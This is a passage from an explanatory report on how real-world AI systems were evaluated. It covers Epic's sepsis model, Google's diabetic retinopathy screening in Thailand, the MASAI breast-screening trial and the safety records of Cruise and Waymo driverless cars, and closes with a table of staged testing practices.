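Some of the high AUC comes from easy cases. Dutta and colleagues evaluated a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham in a silent trial, with its scores hidden from clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3. But 68% of these were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most such patients are easy to distinguish from those with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The overall AUC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three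 common definitions of sepsis. Using only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the Sepsis-3 AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, but using only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower it.

False alarms remain common because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where version 2 had its highest AUC, 0.92, about 18 in every 1,000 encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. The model caught 11 of the 18 but also wrongly flagged 39 of the other 982 (4%), so about four in five alerts were false. With repeated alerts included, staff across the four health systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

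The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Version 2 needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%, although no system could have given much warning for patients already so ill on arrival.

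Wong and colleagues recommend reducing the number of alerts by muting them for several hours after the first. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found that this can seriously reduce the system's accuracy. The study tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the researchers got an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked throughout each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one. Muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC further, to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later, correct one. Local training might improve these figures, but a hospital should test its muting rule along with the model.

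Under the new definition, the data still depend on doctors' decisions. Sepsis-3 studies usually identify a suspected infection by an order for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a case. The recorded onset is also late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Most studies would count an alert three hours before onset as early, but these clinicians would typically have begun treatment by then.

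These evaluations did not measure whether version 2 reduces deaths, which would take a randomized trial to establish.

### How the model spread without a public trial

Hospitals that already used Epic's records could turn on the sepsis model without buying or connecting a separate product. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their handling of sepsis, which gave them a reason to want it. According to the 2021 study, the model spread because of "the ease of integration" and loose federal regulation. No rule required Epic to publish a trial first, and no central system existed for reporting harm from faulty medical AI, according to Pew Charitable Trusts.

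Epic's performance figures circulated among customers in confidential documents that had not gone through peer review. A hospital could have checked the figures against its own records, as Michigan did, without putting patients at risk. Many lacked the staff to do so, and an editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work. Hospitals that did not check the figures were relying on Epic's definition, probably without realizing how much the figures depended on it.

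In August 2025, four years after the test was published, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

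## Medical imaging: from good accuracy figures to trials in clinics

Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before anyone outside the company had published a test of it. Google moved more slowly with its software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that is a leading cause of preventable blindness. It published accuracy figures in 2016, then sent researchers to watch nurses use the system in Thai clinics before releasing it widely. The researchers found a practical problem that the main accuracy figures did not reflect. In breast screening, Swedish researchers ran a randomized trial of AI with more than 100,000 women.

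### Accuracy on stored photographs

Doctors can treat diabetic retinopathy if they catch it early, and they usually look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. Many countries have too few specialists to examine everyone with diabetes. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 128,175 of these photographs, which 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded. They tested whether it could pick out eyes that needed a specialist's attention, taking the majority view of seven or eight ophthalmologists as the correct answer for each test photograph.

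The larger of the two test sets had 9,963 photographs from 4,997 patients, and the system's AUC on it was 0.991. At the setting meant for screening, sensitivity was 97.5% and specificity, the share of photographs without the disease that the system cleared, was 93.4%. Results on photographs from three French hospitals were similar. In Google's announcement, *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease*, Peng and Gulshan (2016) called the performance "on-par with that of ophthalmologists" but said a lot of work remained.

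These figures leave out 1,158 photographs, 12% of the larger set, that the ophthalmologists considered not fully gradable. In a second analysis, Gulshan and colleagues included those photographs and counted poor quality as a reason for referral. Specificity at the screening setting fell to 84.0%. Based on the published counts, the system would have wrongly flagged about 1,270 photographs instead of about 535, and would have flagged roughly a third of all photographs.

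The share of poor photographs depended heavily on where they came from. Only 3 of the 1,748 French photographs were ungradable, so a test on that set alone would not have revealed the problem. But a quarter of the training photographs that Google had checked for quality were not fully gradable.

Gulshan and colleagues called for research on whether the system would work in clinics. The next large test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* by Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), used 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening program. It tested the system in a new country but again included only gradable photographs.

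### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and getting a result could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give one in under ten minutes. It already had the European CE mark, which Thailand accepts. MIT Technology Review pointed out in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that the rules for such approvals focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require a product to improve patients' health.

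For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. According to MIT Technology Review, the deep learning system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the pictures were blurred or had dark areas.

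Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for anyone who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses found these referrals frustrating when they saw no sign of disease in the image. Some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted.

The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. A test on stored photographs would not have revealed these delays, because the files are already on the computer.

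When the system worked, nurses could immediately identify patients with signs of disease and refer them sooner. Emma Beede, who led the field study, said one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

### Why a safe threshold can block a clinic

Google had good reason to make the system reject poor images, since blur can hide the damage it is meant to detect. In a laboratory test, rejected images drop out of the sample, which usually improves the measured accuracy, but in a clinic the patients whose images are rejected still need a result.

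Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 8% of whom have disease that needs a specialist. The system rejects the images of 20% of the patients, and the clinic refers all of those patients. For everyone else, the system is as accurate as it was on the gradable photographs in 2016.

| Image | Patients | Referred | Referred patients with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 200 | 200 | 16 |
| Graded | 800 | 111 | 62 |
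| Total | 1,000 | 311 | 78 |

If the system could grade every image, the clinic would refer about 139 people and find the same number of cases. Rejected images more than double the number of referrals, in a country that wanted the system because it had so few specialists. The real number could be even higher, because clinics photograph both eyes of most patients and one bad picture may be enough for a referral. But diseased eyes may be harder to photograph, in which case more of the 200 would have eye disease.

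A strict image-quality threshold protects patients from a false all-clear, but a patient whose image is rejected and who can't make a second trip gets no result. Accuracy figures for gradable images exclude such patients. A looser threshold would send fewer people away, but the system would have to judge images in which it might miss disease.

In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that Google's team avoided this choice by changing the study's protocol. Eye specialists reviewed the ungradable images along with the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. An experienced doctor can often get something useful from an image that the software rejects. The change still used specialists' time, but it spared some patients an unnecessary journey and did not require Google to retrain the model.

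### Accuracy on patients in the clinic

The field study ran alongside a larger one that measured the system's accuracy on patients as they came in. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. Between December 2018 and March 2020, the system screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard, and the researchers also compared the system with them. A separate group of retina specialists decided the correct answers.

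| For disease that threatens sight | AI system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

Of every 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, the system missed about 9 and the regional specialists about 15. Of the three differences, only this one was statistically significant. The system's sensitivity was lower than the 97.5% from 2016, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier test also counted milder disease.

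The clinics referred 31.5% of patients because of eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. The second analysis from 2016, which added the poor-quality photographs back in, had implied a similar proportion. The match may be a coincidence, since one figure counts patients and the other counts photographs, but that analysis would have been more useful than the headline figures to a clinic planning its appointments.

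The Thai study is much stronger evidence than a test on stored photographs. But it had no randomly assigned control group, and accuracy alone does not prevent blindness. The study did not establish whether patients who got an immediate result were more likely to see a specialist or to keep their sight.

Google has since put the system, now called ARDA, into routine use. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reported that ARDA had screened over 200,000 patients, starting with one in Madurai, India. One lesson Google drew was that the quality of training data matters more than the quantity, and that the data should reflect the variety found in real clinics. The number of patients screened shows how widely clinics use ARDA, but not how accurate it remains. To measure accuracy, specialists would have to keep grading a sample of images from routine use, including those the system rejects.

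### A randomized trial of breast screening

Mammography programs in Europe normally have two radiologists read each set of breast X-rays, and radiologists are scarce. Replacing some of these readings with software would save a lot of time, but would be acceptable only if it didn't lead to more missed cancers.

Researchers first studied this question using old images. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on earlier mammograms from 429 women whose cancer had appeared between screenings. One author worked for ScreenPoint Medical, which makes mammography software. This kind of study can show whether software marks the right spot, but a radiologist in a screening program sees that mark among many false ones and may dismiss it.

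The MASAI trial, led by principal investigator Kristina Lång, tested radiologists and software together. Public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society funded it. The trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022 and randomly assigned them to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025).

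In the AI group, ScreenPoint's Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after finishing their own reading. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

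| Result | AI-supported | Usual two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 29% more cancers found and 44% fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms.

The radiologists did a lot to keep false alarms down. The software put 1.2% of examinations in an extra-high-risk category. Radiologists were told to call these women back unless the finding was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9% of them. The trial could have had a very different result if the software had decided whom to call back.

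The software failed to score 368 examinations, or 0.7%. Radiologists read these in the usual way, so the women did not have to make another trip, unlike patients in Thailand whose images the system there had rejected. The failure rate was far lower than in Thailand, but even a high rate would mainly have taken up more of the radiologists' time.

Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI increased detection by only 4 to 5%. Those studies used AI differently, and at least some of their software was different too. The benefit therefore seems to depend on both how well the software reads images and how a clinic uses it.

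### Why interval cancers are a better test

Finding more cancers is not always good for patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and a woman diagnosed with one gets surgery or other treatment she doesn't need. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. A system that found only harmless cancers could still have a high detection rate.

The 76 extra cancers in the AI group were mostly small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes, a kind worth finding early. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers (abnormal cells that have not spread into nearby tissue) than the control group. These cancers are a common source of overdiagnosis. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group, so some overdiagnosis is possible.

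The number of interval cancers is a better indication of benefit than the number of tumors found. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last scheduled one. Their number falls only when screening catches cancers that would otherwise have come to light within that period, so finding harmless tumors cannot reduce it. The measure is incomplete because it leaves out the benefit to a woman when AI finds a dangerous tumor that would otherwise have gone unnoticed until the next screening.

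*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 and 93 women. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher.

Some accounts left out this uncertainty. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) introduced the result by saying that AI-assisted screening had "achieved a 12% reduction" in interval cancers. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly called the reduction nonsignificant.

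### What non-inferiority means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance that up to 20% worse would be acceptable, so the trial would succeed if the whole plausible range for the ratio of interval cancer rates stayed below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a range of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial passed narrowly.

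This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, and needing 44% fewer readings is a large one. But the 20% limit is a judgment about how much risk is worth accepting. At the control group's rate, it would allow about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Passing the test doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, let alone that AI is better.

Even 100,000 women were barely enough because interval cancers are so rare. The two groups had only about 175 between them. If these had been split evenly, the plausible range would have reached about 1.34 and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority. A trial would need nearly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a real 12% reduction.

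Gommers and colleagues also reported that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, which was statistically significant. They calculated it by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, this gives

338 / (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%.

Finding a harmless tumor raises sensitivity because it adds one to both the top and the bottom of this fraction. The higher sensitivity is therefore weaker evidence of benefit to patients than a clear fall in interval cancers would have been. The AI group's lower counts of interval cancers larger than 20 mm (38 versus 48) and of subtypes with a worse outlook (43 versus 59) are more encouraging, although the researchers presented them only as descriptions.

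The trial is good evidence that using AI this way can save a health service's radiologists a great deal of time without a large increase in missed cancers. This use of AI probably also catches some dangerous cancers earlier, but the evidence for that is less certain.

### One country and one system

All four sites were in one part of Sweden and used the same AI system and the same brand of mammography machine. Swedish radiologists call back few women, about 2% in this trial, so the effect on false alarms could differ in countries where radiologists call back more. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, which Swedish clinics do not routinely collect, although up to 35% of eligible women had an immigrant background.

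The 16 radiologists were also experienced. Eleven read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had been reading screening images for over five years. Less experienced radiologists might gain more from the software's marks, or might find it harder to dismiss the wrong ones.

The European expert panel cites two studies from elsewhere in which detection was 17% and 18% higher with AI support. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of the increase.

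### Years of testing and months between releases

Google published its first accuracy results for the eye system in November 2016 and the results from Thai clinics in 2022. MASAI took four years and nine months from the first woman enrolled to the result on interval cancers. Much of that time was unavoidable, because the researchers had to wait two years after the last screening for interval cancers to appear and then about six months for the cancer registry to record them.

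They did publish some results earlier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found that detection had not fallen. The full detection figures followed in February 2025, almost a year before the main result.

Chatbots change much faster. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, made several major updates to it, and retired it in about the time the MASAI trial took just to enroll participants.

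Mammography software changes more slowly, but it also changed during the trial. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, so more of those cancers would get a second reading in a program like MASAI's. It gave the highest score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update seems to have made the software better at recognizing cancers that radiologists already find, but not those they miss.

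## Driverless cars: long testing and conditions still unmet

Driverless cars have been tested in real conditions for longer than most of the products described so far. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, began as a Google research project in 2009 and did not offer passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025. A year later, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept entering construction zones.

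### Where a car may drive

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developer designed it for, such as particular streets, speeds, weather and times of day. Permits for driverless cars apply to a stated domain. A car approved for dry city streets at up to 30 miles per hour may be very safe there and dangerous on a snowy highway. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the domain is part of any safety claim, so extending the claim to new conditions takes new evidence.

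Companies usually begin in simulation, where they can run thousands of versions of a dangerous situation without risk to anyone. They then test on public roads with a safety driver, who takes over when the system makes a mistake. Next they remove the driver, often with employees as the first passengers, and finally they open the service to the public. They repeat much of this for each new city or type of road.

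Simulation covers only the situations that developers put into it. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructing human crashes does not test for mistakes that only a machine would make.

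Tests with safety drivers have a different weakness, because nobody knows what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. California has required companies to report these takeovers, called disengagements. Lin and colleagues warn against using them to rank companies, since companies choose their own routes and vehicles. A company that tests on quiet streets will report few disengagements even if its software is poor.

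### How many miles are enough?

A simple formula called the rule of three shows how much a clean record proves. Suppose that each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

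For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need

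3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The test is also very hard to pass. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through 275 million miles without a death. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74 and the required distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a company whose cars matched human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance. No company could drive that far before launch, so safety studies mostly count injuries and airbag deployments, which are far more common than deaths.

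The formula works only if every mile carries the same risk, so the test miles must resemble the miles the cars will drive later, and often they don't. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A system exactly as good as human drivers in both cities would therefore look more than three times as dangerous in San Francisco as in Phoenix. This is distribution shift again, and more test miles in Phoenix would not correct it. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts after a major software update, because different software drove the earlier miles.

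### Cruise and the woman under the car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, quickly expanded the conditions in which its driverless cars operated. In June 2022 California let it charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at speeds up to 30 miles per hour, except in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the state let it carry paying passengers throughout the city at any hour.

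Cruise had reported 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles, and by that fall it had driven about 5 million. By the rule of three, even a record of no deaths over 5 million miles would rule out only death rates above 60 per 100 million miles, about 55 times the rate for human drivers.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

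Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and published their findings in January 2024. Exponent found that the woman's legs were visible to one side camera the whole time, but that the software did not track them after the impact. An attentive human driver would have noticed the collision and not driven on.

Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, because a stopped car can cause another crash. The maneuver would have passed a test that only checked whether the car cleared the lane, and few testers would have thought to include a case where a person was already under the car.

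Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next day, when the company began meeting with officials. Its staff played a video but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing that part. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it could view only the footage up to the first stop. Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety agency also omitted the dragging.

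The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. It recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds to a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

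The omission probably hurt Cruise more than the collision did, since another driver had caused the first impact. It also exposed a weakness in the supervision of these cars. Regulators usually have to rely on the company to tell them what a car did, because the company holds the video and the logs.

### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes far more about its crashes. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 183 instead of 1,024. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 instead of 58.

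Waymo's crash figures come from federally required reports and include any crash that injured anyone, whoever was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo weights these toward the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ a lot within a city. A journal article by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), describes the method and covers the first 56.7 million miles.

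Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo adjusts its figure for the human rate upward. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and its rate for those is 82% lower than the human rate.

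### What critics question

The first objection is that Waymo analyzed its own record. Lin and colleagues consider this tension unavoidable, because the operator has both the mileage data needed for a fair comparison and a stake in the result. They call for open methods and independent replication where possible, but do not consider such studies invalid. Waymo lets anyone download its crash list, mileage and human comparison figures, which makes its claims much easier to check than Nabla's or Epic's.

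In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The results by city, from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), differ from Waymo's in a surprising way:

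| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Reduction according to Waymo | Reduction according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |

San Francisco is the best of the three cities in Waymo's analysis and the worst in the IIHS study. The human rate of 6.71 may look too high, but halving it would still leave Waymo with an 80% reduction. The two studies probably count different crashes, since the overall Waymo rate in the IIHS study is nearly twice Waymo's own rate for injury crashes. Waymo's cars may have many minor collisions in San Francisco's dense traffic but few that hurt anyone. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) points out that crash data for driverless cars are much harder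 to sort through than data for human drivers. Still, both studies found fewer crashes in all three cities.

A second dispute concerns the human drivers in the comparison. They include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change current road safety, and that there are no good records of how many miles sober drivers cover. There is better evidence on the age of cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. New safety features therefore explain little of the difference.

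Waymo's figures also count crashes that its cars did nothing to cause. Of its 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, and in many of these another driver probably ran into the Waymo. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed the 45 most serious crashes from several months before its September 2025 article and found that very few were Waymo's fault. The clearest case of fault was a wheel that came off, which was a mechanical failure rather than a software error. Judged by fault, Waymo's record looks better than the 82% figure.

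In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that Waymo's vehicles and software keep changing, so the technology may differ from what it was when the cars drove many of the miles in the average. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyze. Both points are correct, but a fault introduced by one update could easily go unnoticed in a total covering several years.

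Reimer also objects to calling the cars autonomous, because remote staff can help when a car gets stuck. The crash rates therefore reflect the cars and the remote staff together. This is the right measure for passengers, but it is less informative about the software alone.

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful one. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that distance would be enough only if nobody died. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's car was not to blame, but the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also counts deaths regardless of fault.

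The comparison also doesn't cover snow or freeways. Its cities get no appreciable snow, and Waymo excludes freeways because it has driven too few miles on them.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo tested its cars on freeways for years before it offered freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025. Problems with construction zones became public within about six months. Waymo recalled its robotaxis after they had entered highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*). It also paused freeway rides and planned a software update (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*).

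Waymo began restoring freeway rides in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, highway patrol cars were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280 when a Waymo tried to pass them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

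On November 11 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the restriction covers driverless testing as well as passenger service. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It told reporters that the recent incidents were largely isolated and had caused no collisions or injuries.

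The word "isolated" is hard to reconcile with Waymo's own recall documents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. These came after the earlier recall and the changes that were supposed to fix the problem. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. A second recall of the same size concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed with a software update.

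Waymo had no final fix for closed lanes as of November 30. As an interim remedy, it is keeping driverless cars off freeways. The cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban, and it has set no date.

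### A good average and a rare situation

The freeway ban is consistent with Waymo's safety record, because the record covers surface streets and an incursion that hurts nobody doesn't count as an injury crash. Even if all 24 known incidents (13 before the first recall and 11 in the fall) had injured someone and Waymo had included them in its comparison, its total would have risen from 183 injury crashes to 207, and its advantage would have fallen from 82% to 80%. Such a small change shows that the average is a poor measure of the danger to road workers.

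A strong average safety record is good evidence about the situations that make up most of the miles driven. It is the most useful measure available to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary driver on a city street, and it strongly favors Waymo. It is weak evidence about situations too rare to affect the average, such as a closed lane or a person under the car.

To measure how well a car handles closed lanes, testers should count closures instead of miles. By the rule of three, showing that a car mishandles fewer than one closure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake. If a car met one closure every 10,000 freeway miles, that would take 30 million miles of ordinary driving. Testers can collect these encounters faster by seeking out construction zones with a specialist at the wheel or by building them on a test track. They would need many different layouts,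 because 3,000 passes through the same row of cones would reveal little about how the car handles a closure marked by a single truck.

Waiting for such evidence can also do harm. Waymo cites another RAND study, which compared releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found in its model that early release prevented more harm. The argument is serious because people are injured on the roads every day, but it applies only where the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo has good evidence of that for city streets. It has published no comparable figures for freeways, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes by sending some passengers back to human drivers.

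## Testing practices that could close the gap

Companies can test most AI products in stages, as driverless car companies do, starting with methods that put nobody at risk. The table lists seven practices in the order a company would normally use them.

| Practice | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written claim | Promises too vague to test | Whether the claim is true | Some staff time, and less freedom in advertising |
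| External validation | Poor accuracy at a new site | How people react to the output | Access to records with reliable answers |
| Test with real users | Missing information and misunderstood replies | Rare errors | Recruiting people and judging the results |
| Silent trial | Errors, missing data and delays on live cases | Effects on decisions | Engineering, and a wait that benefits no user |
| Staged release | Problems that arise when people act on the output | Slow or very rare harm | Slower growth, and staff to review cases |
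| Randomized trial | Whether the product improves outcomes | Very rare harm, and the effects of later versions | Many participants, and months or years |
| Monitoring | Rare failures and changes over time | Errors that nobody notices | Staff and data for as long as people use the product |

Few products need all seven practices at full scale. A tool that tells people whether to go to the hospital probably needs a randomized trial, but one that suggests recipes doesn't.

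### A claim that a test could disprove

A claim like "detects sepsis early" is hard to disprove because it doesn't specify the patients, the setting or the acceptable error. A hospital could check a more specific claim, for example that the software flags at least 60% of sepsis cases among adults admitted there before a clinician orders antibiotics, with no more than five false alerts for each correct one.

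Lin and colleagues call such a statement an evaluation contract. It also specifies how many opportunities the system had to fail, how the company collected the data, and what it is comparing the system with. Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar document, a Validity Case, that also sets out what the institution will do if the evidence falls short, such as narrowing the permitted use, withdrawing the claim, or reconsidering decisions it has already made about people.

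Writing a precise claim takes little effort, but a company may resist because such a claim is easier to disprove. Hospitals that bought Epic's original sepsis model might have asked harder questions if Epic had stated prominently in the model's documents that it defined the start of sepsis as the time a clinician acted.

### Testing before anyone relies on the output

External validation can often use old records, as the University of Michigan's test of the Epic model did. One outside site is rarely enough, since the same software can do well at one hospital and poorly at another.

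Tests with real users can start small. If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 30 users runs into it is 1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%. Watching 30 people type their questions would therefore reveal most of the common problems. Estimating how often each one occurs takes far more people, such as the 1,298 in the randomized trial of health chatbots by Bean and colleagues.

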